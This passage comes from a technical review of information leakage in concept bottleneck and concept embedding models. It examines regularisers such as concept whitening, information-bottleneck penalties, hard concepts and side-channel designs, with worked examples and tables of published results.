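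Increasing $w$ also reduces the label error, because larger weights make the head's predictions more confident on images where the two concepts agree. At λ = 1, leakage can begin once the weights exceed 2. At λ = 10, they have to exceed 20, and training may end before they grow that large. With all three concepts, however, the label error can shrink towards zero without leakage, and the pressure towards leakage shrinks as the error does.

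A head that is too simple creates a similar lasting error. In experiments with misspecified heads, Parisini and colleagues found that a high λ was generally not enough to remove the additional leakage.

### The two vectors of a concept embedding model

The CEMs that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed for incomplete concept sets give the head a mixture of a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept. An image network first summarises the input as a list of numbers, and two small layers per concept turn this list into the vectors $\hat{c}_i^+$ and $\hat{c}_i^-$. A scoring function, which all concepts share, then computes the probability from both vectors:

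$$\hat{p}_i = \sigma\left(W_s[\hat{c}_i^+, \hat{c}_i^-] + b_s\right).$$

The probability also sets the proportions of the mixture. If $\hat{p}_i = 0.1$, the head receives 10% of the "present" vector and 90% of the "absent" one.

Training minimises the joint loss

$$L_y(f(\hat{c}), y) + \lambda L_c(\hat{p}, c).$$

The label loss applies to the head's output, which depends on the mixed vectors, while the concept loss applies to the probabilities. Each concept is annotated with a single 0 or 1, so the concept loss has no "true vector" to compare with the mixed one.

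With 16 numbers in each vector, the probability depends on 32 numbers, but only through one weighted sum. So the vectors can change in the 31 remaining directions without affecting the concept loss. Raising λ constrains the weighted sum more tightly but leaves those directions as free as before.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue instead that the concepts supervise the whole vector, and they support this with a concept alignment score. They group images with similar vectors for a concept, check whether the images in each group share the concept's true value, and average the results over different numbers of groups. CEMs scored about as well as ordinary CBMs or better.

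However, the score does not penalise extra information. In the usual bird dataset, all images of a species have the same concept labels, so vectors that sorted the images only by species would score perfectly whenever there were at least 200 groups, one for each species. The plotted vectors for "has white wings" showed some of this structure. They formed one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without, and birds of the same species tended to lie close together within each cluster.

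Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a CEM on only 28 of the 112 bird attributes. A linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its vectors with an average accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for a model whose bottleneck was the same size but mostly had no concept supervision. They count this as evidence that CEM vectors are more interpretable. By the definitions used for leakage, it could equally show that the vectors contain information about concepts they do not represent. Some of the accuracy must come from correlations between the attributes themselves. Training a classifier on the true values of the 28 attributes would show how much.

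### From the probabilities to the vectors

CTL and ICL are not suited to vectors, so Parisini and colleagues compared CEMs with one another, using three scores without a baseline from the true concepts. Each is an average over concepts or pairs of concepts:

- The label score, $I(\hat{c}_i; y)/H(y)$, measures what a mixed vector reveals about the label.
- The own-concept score, $I(\hat{c}_i; c_i)/H(c_i)$, measures what it reveals about its own concept.
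- The cross-concept score, $I(\hat{c}_i; c_j)/H(c_j)$, measures what it reveals about a different concept.

Across a range of CEMs, task accuracy was closely associated with the label score but not with concept accuracy. This suggests that much of the models' performance comes from label information in the vectors rather than better recognition of the named concepts.

Parisini and colleagues then compared models with low and high values of λ and of $p_{int}$, the probability of replacing a predicted concept with its true value during training. CTL and ICL in the concept probabilities fell as supervision became stronger, much as they do in ordinary CBMs. The vectors' own-concept score rose, as intended, but their cross-concept score rose in a very similar way. No setting improved concept learning while lowering the cross-concept score.

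The researchers conclude that the information leaked through the probabilities is "effectively transferred into the vector representations as interconcept leakage". The measurements show opposite trends in the probabilities and the vectors, but they do not track any particular piece of information from one to the other. The vectors contained label information at every setting, so some of what they held at high λ may have been there all along. Either way, the probabilities shown to the user contain less leaked information, but the head still receives vectors whose contents the user cannot see.

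*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that interconcept leakage is always undesirable, but that leakage about the task can be useful if the concepts are incomplete and the designer controls it well. In their experiments with ordinary CBMs, however, Parisini and colleagues usually found interconcept leakage to be less important than task leakage. They add that interconcept leakage may help a model correct its errors, because information about a poorly predicted concept is still available through other concepts.

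### How much of the rise is real correlation?

Because the cross-concept score has no baseline, it can rise without any leakage. Suppose two concepts are each present in half of all images and agree in 90% of them, and a vector encodes only a guess about the first concept, with errors unrelated to the second. If the guess is right 80% of the time, the vector's own-concept score is 0.28 and its cross-concept score is 0.17. If the guess is always right, the scores are 1 and 0.53. The cross-concept score triples only because the vector represents its own concept better.

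This objection applies only weakly to the artificial datasets. The versions of dSprites and 3dshapes that Parisini and colleagues used for CEMs have uncorrelated concepts, so a vector that contained only its own concept would have a cross-concept score of zero. In TabularToy, the hidden variables behind the concepts have a correlation of 0.25, so each pair of true concepts shares only about 0.02 bits of information. Any cross-concept score clearly above these values reflects either information beyond the named concept or an error in the estimate.

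Their plots of the vectors support this reading. On TabularToy, the vectors for the first concept formed separate clusters according to the values of the second and third concepts, including clusters that the label did not explain.

On the bird photographs and skin lesions, real correlation could account for much more of the rise, and the published scores do not show how much. A possible control is to calculate the same scores for artificial vectors that have as many dimensions as the CEM's but encode only the true concept plus random noise. The correlations between concepts would also be the same, so any remaining difference would be better evidence of leakage.

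### Random interventions during training

The other setting in these experiments, $p_{int}$, controls RandInt, a training rule that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced as a regulariser. For each training image, RandInt independently replaces each concept's $\hat{p}_i$ with the true value with probability $p_{int}$. At test time, the model uses its own probabilities unless a person intervenes.

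RandInt changes which vector the label loss trains. Suppose a concept is present and $\hat{p}_i = 0.6$. Without an intervention, the signal from the label loss reaches the "present" vector with a weight of 0.6 and the "absent" vector with a weight of 0.4. With an intervention, these weights become 1 and 0. The concept loss still trains both vectors, because both contribute to the probability. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this with dropout, since each step trains a randomly chosen variant of the model.

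The replacement also blocks one path by which the label loss can adjust the probability. Normally, training can change $\hat{p}_i$ to give the head a more useful mixture. When the program fixes the mixture at the true value, changing $\hat{p}_i$ no longer affects the predicted label, which may help explain why leakage in the probabilities fell as $p_{int}$ rose. But the label loss still trains the selected vector, so the replacement does not restrict what that vector contains.

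On the bird data, a higher $p_{int}$ slightly reduced accuracy before intervention but made corrections much more useful. The benefit levelled off at around $p_{int} = 0.25$, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues adopted as their default. Espinosa Zarlenga later found that correcting concepts in a CEM trained without RandInt improved its accuracy only slightly with all 112 bird attributes, and did not help with 22. He interprets RandInt as an indirect way of minimising the label loss when every concept is set to its true value, and proposes adding that loss to training directly.

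### Alignment leakage

A CEM can respond well to corrections for a reason that has little to do with what the corrected concept means. For each image, a concept's "aligned" vector is its "present" vector if the concept is present and its "absent" vector if it is not. A correct intervention always selects the aligned vector, so training can improve accuracy under intervention by putting more label information into aligned vectors than into unaligned ones. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

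For example, a user might correct "white wings" from absent to present and see the species prediction improve. The improvement could come from the corrected wing colour, but the "present" vector might also contain more information about the beak or the species itself. The user would then overestimate how much wing colour affects the model's prediction.

Parisini and colleagues measure the difference with an alignment score. Let $T$ be the label score, calculated for the vectors and images in its brackets. Grouping the terms by image gives

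$$\tilde{I}^{(\text{align})} = \left[T(\hat{c}^+ \mid c = 1) - T(\hat{c}^- \mid c = 1)\right] + \left[T(\hat{c}^- \mid c = 0) - T(\hat{c}^+ \mid c = 0)\right].$$

The first bracket covers images where the concept is present, and the second covers images where it is absent. Each compares the aligned vector with the unaligned one. If the label scores are 0.7 and 0.5 when the concept is present, and 0.6 and 0.5 when it is absent, the alignment score is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The score can range from −2 to 2, and zero means that aligned and unaligned vectors are equally informative overall.

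This arrangement makes the score easier to interpret than the cross-concept score. Within each bracket, the true value of the concept is the same for every image, so it cannot help distinguish the labels. The information the score compares must therefore come from something else in the image, possibly including other named concepts.

The score was significantly different from zero on TabularToy and the bird data, and was higher in models with high λ and high $p_{int}$. Alignment leakage did not appear on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesion data, so random interventions do not always cause it. Parisini and colleagues do not explain why only two of the datasets were affected. They suggest that similar mechanisms may help explain why CEMs trained with RandInt often perform well when someone corrects their concepts.

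An earlier test with deliberately wrong corrections fits this suggestion. On the bird and celebrity photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a CEM lost little accuracy after a few wrong corrections, but more as their number increased. They suspected that the wrongly selected vectors still contained useful information about the label. Accuracy would decline this way if those vectors contained less of that information than the correct ones, but also if the head were using the concepts as intended, so the test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

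The two vectors can have an alignment score of zero and still leak, because both may contain the same large amount of label information. Parisini and colleagues note that, once every concept has been corrected, such CEMs can match the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts.

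## Penalties on the concept representation itself

The concept loss makes each prediction contain its concept, but it does little to keep out other information whose signal is small. Several regularisers directly restrict what the predictions can contain. Some make the concepts statistically independent of one another, some limit how much information they hold in total, and the simplest rounds each prediction to 0 or 1.

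### Concept whitening and other independence penalties

If the numbers for wing colour and beak shape were unrelated, neither could reveal anything about the other. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, pursued this idea with a layer that replaces one of the normalisation layers in an image network. The layer first whitens the activations $z$, which means that it shifts, rescales and mixes them until each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated:

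$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so the layer can also turn its axes to line up with the concepts. Training looks for perpendicular axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top \psi(z(x)),$$

where $X_j$ is a set of $n_j$ images that show concept $j$. Those images then get high values on axis $j$.

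Adding the whitening layer changed the accuracy of four networks on a large set of scene photographs by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues also compared the directions of the activations for images of different concepts. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.74 in a standard network and 0.05 in one with the whitening layer. A simpler alternative keeps the network as it is and adds a decorrelation loss such as $\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j)^2$.

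Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether whitening stops leakage, using images of the digits 1 to 6 and the task of deciding whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". Most runs failed to align both axes well, so they examined one that passed all three purity checks from the original work. A small additional network could still predict any of the three concepts from any single axis with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would give about 83%, and knowing the true value of one of the other concepts would not improve on that.

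One explanation is that each axis in an image network is a map, with a value for every region of the image. The purity checks reduce this map to a single number, but the map's full pattern can reveal the digit. Another is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If $u$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with $u^2$ is zero, even though $u$ determines $u^2$.

The result shows that whitened activations can contain a lot of extra information, but not how much of it the head used. In the network Mahinpei and colleagues tested, the layers after whitening averaged each map into one number before the final linear layer, so most of the pattern never reached the head. They also did not report the same check on an unwhitened network, so it is unclear whether whitening reduced leakage. The head's weights were misleading in any case, because the axis for "is a 1" had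 a weight of 0.874 and the axis for "is a 2" had 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

Even complete independence between concepts would prevent only some leakage. In the biopsy example, a model could store signs of metastasis only in the number for tumour grade. If metastasis is unrelated to the other concepts, all the numbers remain independent and the penalty is zero. Storing the same signs in two concepts would make their numbers depend on each other and raise the penalty. An independence penalty therefore discourages spreading a hidden factor across several concepts, but not storing it in a single one.

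*GlanceNets* (2022) aims to separate concepts using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Some of these numbers represent named concepts and feed the head, while the rest only help with reconstruction. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction, correct labels and agreement with the concept annotations. It also penalises departures of the numbers from a chosen distribution, the prior, which encourages each number to represent a separate factor. As a further safeguard, the model does not classify inputs that it reconstructs badly or that do not resemble any class from training.

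### When the true concepts are correlated

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that GlanceNets prevent leakage on data like their training data, but are insufficient when the true concepts are not separate factors. This is usually the case in practice. For example, birds with black wings tend to have black tails. A penalty that forces such concepts to be separate has to distort at least one of them.

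Suppose half of all birds have black wings, half have black tails, and 90% have both or neither. An encoder scores each feature perfectly, with 1 for present and −1 for absent. The scores have a correlation of 0.8, and whitening them as Chen and colleagues do gives the values below. The rotation step would not change these values.

| Bird | Share of birds | Whitened score for "black wing" | Whitened score for "black tail" |
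|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing and black tail | 45% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Black wing only | 5% | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Black tail only | 5% | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| Neither | 45% | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Whitening has reduced the correlation to zero and every score still has the correct sign, but the encoder, which did not leak before, now does. The score for "black wing" is 0.75 if the tail is also black and 2.24 if it is not, so it reveals the tail colour exactly. The whitened score therefore provides a full bit of information about the tail, whereas the true wing colour provides only 0.53 bits.

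Making the concept predictions statistically independent would remove this leakage but also make them inaccurate. Two independent yes-or-no predictions that are each "yes" half the time agree in 50% of cases. The true features agree in 90% of cases, so the error rates of the two predictions must add up to at least 40%. A penalty could avoid this distortion by targeting only the dependence beyond that between the true concepts, which is what the interconcept leakage score measures.

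### Compressing the representation

Another family of penalties limits how much the concept predictions say about the input. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, by Galliamov and colleagues, proposes to maximise

$$I(z; \hat{c}) + I(\hat{c}; y) - \beta I(x; \hat{c}),$$

where $z$ stands for the network's internal features and β sets the strength of the penalty. The intention is to keep what the concepts need for predicting the label and discard other details of the image. In practice, two cross-entropy losses replace the first two terms. One compares the concept predictions with their annotations and the other compares the predicted label with the true one.

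Galliamov and colleagues trained six model families with and without the penalty. They measured leakage with the Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores (OIS and NIS), although ordinary concept errors can also raise both scores. The table gives results on the bird photographs for the version of the penalty that estimates $I(x; \hat{c})$ explicitly. The scores are multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The last column comes from models trained without the half of the concepts that best predict the species.

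| Model | OIS, without → with penalty | NIS, without → with penalty | OIS with half the concepts, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint training | 4.31 → 2.56 | 65.03 → 59.52 | 15.71 → 12.47 |
| Hard, independent training | 3.77 → 3.69 | 65.15 → 64.89 | 14.27 → 14.00 |
| Soft, joint training | 4.69 → 2.00 | 66.25 → 62.31 | 16.29 → 13.23 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 4.30 → 2.57 | 64.22 → 59.81 | 16.01 → 13.05 |
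| IntCEM (a CEM trained with simulated interventions) | 8.74 → 6.07 | 75.41 → 71.28 | 20.85 → 18.04 |
| Autoregressive CBM (predicts concepts one after another) | 3.90 → 2.72 | 62.30 → 59.96 | 14.16 → 11.09 |

Every score fell, though for the hard independent model the change was well within the variation between runs. Species accuracy rose slightly, from 70.8% to 72.6% in the soft joint model. Interventions also worked better. As the researchers corrected more and more groups of concepts, the soft joint model's accuracy averaged about 65% with the penalty and 54% without it.

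It is less clear that compression caused the improvement. In the soft joint models, $I(x; \hat{c})$ was higher with the penalty than without it, although the penalty is meant to lower it. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary CBMs compress too much and lose useful features, while their models keep what matters for the label. The penalised models also add random noise to their concept scores, unlike most of the unpenalised ones. Noise can reduce leakage by itself, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the penalty.

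The strength of the penalty made little difference either. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.9, species accuracy in the soft joint model stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. Galliamov and colleagues call these tests inconclusive. One possible reason, for their second version of the penalty, is that β remains after simplification only in a factor of $1 - \beta$ that multiplies the concept terms, so raising β weakens concept supervision relative to the label loss.

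Some of the reported numbers also need clarification. The probabilistic and autoregressive models have the same unpenalised scores on a set of animal photographs as on the birds, including the same spread between runs. On a third dataset, every OIS and NIS value for the complete concept set is within 0.1 of the corresponding value for the animals, although the datasets have different classes and concepts. According to the implementation details, all the models pass soft concepts to the head, which conflicts with the rows for hard models. The bird results for soft joint models and IntCEM are therefore the safest evidence.

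### What a one-bit budget would keep

A limit on total information applies equally to the named concept and to everything else in the image. Suppose each image has two independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. One is the named concept, which is irrelevant to the label, and the other is a missing factor that determines the label. If the single concept prediction can hold only one bit, it cannot fully encode both features.

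The objective as written favours the missing factor. Whichever factor $\hat{c}$ encodes, $I(z; \hat{c}) = 1$ and $I(x; \hat{c}) = 1$, but only the missing factor adds one bit of information about the label. The model's output for "wing colour" would then be unrelated to the wing.

The concept loss counters this if it is strong enough. Storing only the concept leaves a label loss of one bit, while storing only the missing factor leaves a concept loss of one bit, multiplied by the concept weight λ. Storing the concept therefore gives a lower total loss only if λ is greater than 1. Without the budget, the model could store both, and the concept would leak but still be accurate. A tight budget can therefore turn a leaking concept into an inaccurate one.

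In practice, penalties add to the loss for each bit instead of setting a fixed limit. The table gives the total loss for every choice under two kinds of penalty. The first adds β for each bit about the image, and the second adds γ only for each bit beyond the named concept.

| What the prediction stores | Label loss | Concept loss | Total loss, all information penalised | Total loss, only extra information penalised |
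|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | λ | 1 + λ | 1 + λ |
| The concept | 1 | 0 | 1 + β | 1 |
| The missing factor | 0 | λ | λ + β | λ + γ |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2β | γ |

When a penalty applies to all information, the representation with the lowest total loss depends on the order of λ, β and 1. If λ < β < 1, the model drops the named concept and keeps the missing factor. If 1 < β < λ, it keeps only the concept, as intended. If β is smaller than both λ and 1, it keeps both the concept and the missing factor, and leaks.

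Galliamov and colleagues' main settings, equal weights on the two losses and β = 0.5, would fall in the last range. In this example, their penalty would remove image details that do not help the model, but not a hidden factor that strongly predicts the label. Real concepts are usually relevant to the label, so a model is less likely to drop them. The example therefore shows a risk, not necessarily what happened in the experiments.

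### Penalising only what lies beyond the concept

In the table's last column, storing only the missing factor always costs more than storing both. Increasing γ can therefore push out the missing factor but never the named concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar and colleagues, uses a penalty of this kind. It targets $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information that the representation $z_j$ of concept $j$ holds about the image beyond the concept's true value. With λ as the concept weight, training minimises

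$$L_y + \lambda L_c + \gamma \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x) \,\|\, q(z_j \mid c_j)\big).$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the representation computed from the image with one predicted from the annotation alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the predicted value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder produces a score $f_j(x)$ and adds random noise with a variance of 1, so the divergence becomes half the squared distance between $f_j(x)$ and that predicted value.

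Without noise, a tiny difference between two scores can carry a full bit, but with noise of this size, a shift of 0.1 carries less than 0.002 bits. The penalty also allows for uncertainty. If the image gives no indication of whether the concept is present, the best score under the penalty is 0, halfway between the two targets. Unlike the independence penalties, it does not penalise natural correlations, such as whatever wing colour itself reveals about the tail.

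To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some factors or attributes from the concept set and measured how much the representation revealed about them once the true concepts were known. Each cell below gives this leakage as a percentage of the uncertainty about the withheld factors, followed by label accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
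|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1 / 99.9% | 10.7 / 92.7% | 6.7 / 46.0% | 0.0 / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured solids) | 18.1 / 100% | 2.5 / 100% | 0.2 / 32.2% | 0.0 / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5 / 73.8% | 18.0 / 72.4% | 18.1 / 70.8% | 17.6 / 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 / 77.6% | 3.4 / 78.3% | 2.8 / 77.4% | 2.4 / 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 / 91.1% | 1.0 / 90.6% | 0.9 / 90.1% | 0.7 / 88.7% |

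Leakage almost always fell as the penalty grew. The models in the last three columns all contain the noise, so comparing them gives better evidence of the penalty's own effect than a comparison with a noise-free model would. Concept accuracy barely fell; on the bird data, it was 96.3% in the ordinary CBM and 95.8% with the strong penalty.

The Shapes3D row also shows how a leakage score can miss the most important information. The label is the object's shape, but the score covers only the colours of the floor and wall. With the weak penalty, leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model predicted the label perfectly. The true concepts cannot support such accuracy, since models that pass binary concepts to the head reached just 29.7%. The weakly penalised model had discarded most of the colour information but must still have encoded the shape in its concepts. Only a stronger penalty removed the shape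 information, and accuracy then fell sharply.

Factors irrelevant to the label were much easier to remove. In Shapes3D, an ordinary CBM retained 20.6% of the information about an object's orientation, although this didn't help it predict the label. Even the weak penalty reduced this to zero.

The penalty achieved little on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues point out that complete removal is difficult when images vary greatly. Concept errors may also contribute, because about 15% of the concept predictions on CIFAR-10 are wrong, and a wrong prediction can reveal what the image really shows. On the bird, CIFAR-10 and animal datasets, models with weak or medium penalties responded best to interventions as long as some concepts remained uncorrected, though the differences were very small on the animal dataset.

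A developer cannot measure leakage about factors that nobody has annotated, which makes γ hard to choose. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using OIS as a stand-in, because its rank correlation with their measure was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets. The Shapes3D result is a reason to also compare label accuracy with that of a model with hard concepts.

### Binary concepts

Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 removes the intermediate values that can carry extra information in soft concepts. A hard prediction that is always correct equals the true concept, so it carries no extra information.

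Rounding the concepts to hard values lowers label accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues report 65.0% for a hard joint model on the bird data, compared with 70.8% for a soft one. The gap is far wider when the concepts omit information the label depends on, as in Shapes3D. Some of the lost accuracy came from leakage, but rounding also discards the model's legitimate uncertainty.

Improving the concepts can recover part of the loss. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a shop where acidic grapefruit and small apples sell. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales, because about half of each kind sells. Replacing them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" makes binary concepts fully predictive.

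Rounding also affects only what the head receives. On MPI3D, the unrounded scores of an autoregressive CBM held nearly the same amount of information about the withheld factor as those of an ordinary CBM (28.2% and 28.1%). The head cannot use that information, but a person who reads the unrounded scores as degrees of confidence may still misinterpret them.

Leakage can survive when concept predictions are rounded to 0 or 1, because the errors can carry information. If a concept prediction is wrong 3% of the time, its errors can hold up to 0.19 bits beyond the true value. Across 112 bird attributes, that adds up to about 22 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6. This is an upper limit, and nothing suggests that ordinary errors come close to it. Rounding also preserves the concept patterns that nearly encode the species, which Saralajew and colleagues found in models trained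 on majority-vote labels.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to irrelevant concepts. They cite the random binary concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues, which held no information beyond their true values. Such concepts are still a problem for explanations, because a long list of accurate but irrelevant concepts can encode the label.

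Sun and colleagues' remedy, SupCBM, replaces the trained head with a fixed table listing which concepts count towards each class. A language model proposes the concepts for every class, and each training image gets annotations only from its own class's list. SupCBM then adds up the concept probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. They argue that two classes can then differ only through concepts they do not share.

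The table restricts which concepts the model can use, but not what information their probabilities contain. SupCBM still sums soft values, and the label loss trains the concept layer directly. Since the head is fixed, only the concept layer can adapt to that loss. The annotations also depend on the class, so they can pass label information to the concepts, as in VLG-CBM. On the bird data, SupCBM reached 85.98% accuracy, close to the 86.41% of a classifier that used the image features without concepts.

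To measure leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts from trained models and treated a fast drop in accuracy as a sign of low leakage. SupCBM's accuracy dropped fastest. A model with random concepts still classified about 90% of flower images correctly after losing its top 10% of concepts. The test did not include a standard hard CBM, so it provides little evidence about how much leakage survives rounding. It also measures how heavily a model relies on a few concepts, not whether those concepts match their names. A model that copied each class label into a single concept would fail once those concepts were removed, so the test would rate it as almost free of leakage.

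## Side channels, and attempts to restrict them

When the concept set is incomplete, keeping leaked information out of the concept predictions lowers accuracy. A side channel can carry the missing information separately, as extra values that the model computes from the image and passes to the head along with the concepts. If these values supply the missing information, the error in the predicted label is small, so the label loss has little effect on the concept predictions. But users cannot interpret the extra values, and the head may come to rely on them more than on the concepts.

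### Designs

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many published designs share one structure. With $z$ for the side channel's output, the predicted label follows

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z).$$

The designs differ in what $z$ contains and in how the head uses it.

| Design | What the side channel carries | What the head does with it |
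|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector with no assigned meaning | Feeds it to a neural network together with the concepts |
| CBM with additional unsupervised concepts | Unnamed concepts, and a weight for every concept | Computes a weighted sum |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | A single value | Adds it to a score computed from the concepts |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | Two vectors per concept | Mixes them according to the concept's probability |
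| Concept Memory Reasoner | A choice from a learned list of logic rules | Applies the chosen rule to the concepts |

Treating a CEM's vectors as a side channel fits the earlier finding that concept supervision leaves them largely unconstrained. However, adding capacity is not enough to stop leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unnamed unit, it did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named concepts still leaked information about it.

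### A side channel for hard concepts

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined a side channel with hard concepts. Their side channel consists of binary "latent concepts" that nobody has annotated. Training maximises the average of

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[p(y \mid c, z)\right].$$

The first term fits the concept predictions to their annotations. The second fits the head and the side channel to the label using the true concepts $c$, so the label loss never passes through the concept predictions. It can still affect image features that the concept predictions and the side channel share.

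A user can also switch the side channel off. A small network learns to guess $z$ from the concepts, and the head then uses that guess instead of the values from the image. The same network helps to estimate a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

which is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. In the earlier task with one of three concepts missing, the other two provide 0.5 bits about the label and the image provides the full bit, so $C = 0.5$.

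Havasi and colleagues saw a further reason why hard models do worse than soft ones. An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, so it cannot express that an animal has either fur or scales. If it gives each a probability of 50%, a quarter of its samples have both and another quarter have neither. Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts already sampled:

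$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

If the model samples "fur", it can then set "scales" to absent. A correction can also change concepts sampled earlier. When a person marks "scales" as present, the model weights each sample by how probable that correction is given the concepts before it. Samples with "fur" get a weight of zero, so the model no longer predicts "fur".

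They tested the encoder on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 through 22 concepts, such as "severe fever". Both concept sets were complete, and these models had no side channel. Concept accuracy in the table is the share of examples with every concept correct, a much stricter measure than the usual average over concepts.

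| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The bird model with λ = 0.01 almost never got all 112 concepts right, yet it identified the species as well as the autoregressive model did. Havasi and colleagues attribute the low concept accuracy of soft models to leakage, which can explain at most part of the gap. The encoders of the independent soft model and the hard model were both trained on the concepts alone, yet their concept accuracies differ by 20 points on the birds. Training time may explain this difference, since the soft bird models trained for 60 passes through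 the data, the hard one for 150 and the autoregressive one for 200. On the hospital data, where all the models trained for 20 passes, the independent soft model and the hard model had the same concept accuracy.

To test the side channel, the researchers withheld groups of concepts and gave the model 20 latent concepts for the hospital data and 100 for the bird data. With the side channel on, the hard model's label accuracy matched that of a leaking soft joint model. With it off, accuracy matched that of a hard model without a side channel. The researchers conclude that the side channel holds precisely the information that the soft model leaks, but two models can reach the same accuracy with different information. The 100 binary latent concepts in the bird model could also easily encode the full species label.

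Havasi and colleagues found that interventions still worked in a model with a side channel, although Koh and colleagues had worried that the channel might encode the label and make them useless. On the hospital data, corrections helped as much as in a hard model trained on all the concepts. On the bird data, they helped less when only one or two groups of concepts were corrected, but the gap soon closed as more were corrected. One likely reason is that the head was trained on true concepts. Predicted concepts are less reliable, so a head trained on them is more likely to rely on the side channel.

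### How the side channel can take over

Suppose that a concept is always predicted correctly and matches a yes-or-no label in 95% of images. The side channel can use any evidence in the image, and its output matches the label in 98%. Both labels are equally common, and the mismatches of the two signals are independent. Writing each signal as 1 or −1, the best linear head computes the score

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,c + \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}\,z = 2.94\,c + 3.89\,z$$

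and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. Because 3.89 is larger than 2.94, the sign of the score always follows the side channel. Changing the concept changes the model's confidence but never its answer.

Examining the concept alone would not uncover this, because its prediction equals its true value and so has no leakage of any kind. The head's weights also look reassuring, since 43% of the total weight is on the concept. Tighter regularisation of the concept would not help, because the concept is already fully faithful. Minimising the label loss increases reliance on whichever signal predicts the label better, and a side channel trained only to predict the label has an advantage.

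An energy-based CBM is a more extreme case. It scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, and predicts the combination that fits best. This model had the near-zero leakage scores in *Measuring What Matters*. Its settings give the concepts little influence on the predicted label, since the fit between image and label has a weight of 1 and the fit between concepts and label has a weight of 0.01.

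The benchmark uses pictures of two types of fictional robots. Once a person corrects a concept, the energy-based model stops using the image and predicts the type from the concepts alone. With the concepts that determine the type, its accuracy was 87.3% before any correction. It fell to 85.0% when a person could correct at most one concept per robot, and rose to 91.0% only when the person could correct them all.

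The researchers also "corrected" concepts to the values that the model had already predicted, rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.2 points, although no concept had switched between true and false. The intervention had switched the model to a different way of predicting. A user who saw the label change would wrongly attribute the change to the concepts.

Concept supervision still affected the label, but only through the image features that both predictions share. In another experiment, the concept list omitted some of the foot shapes in the test images. Removing the concept terms from the loss raised average accuracy over four runs from about 75% to 82%, because learning the incomplete concepts had made the shared features less useful for predicting the type. The concepts in the model with the lowest leakage scores therefore contributed little to its predictions beyond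 making them less accurate.

### Dropping the side channel at random

One restriction is to switch off the whole side channel at random during training, so that the head must learn to predict without it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this kind of dropout in a model called CREAM, whose side channel supplies one number per class. CREAM also limits which concepts can influence which classes, using a graph provided by the designer. For instance, the score for "T-shirt" can depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes".

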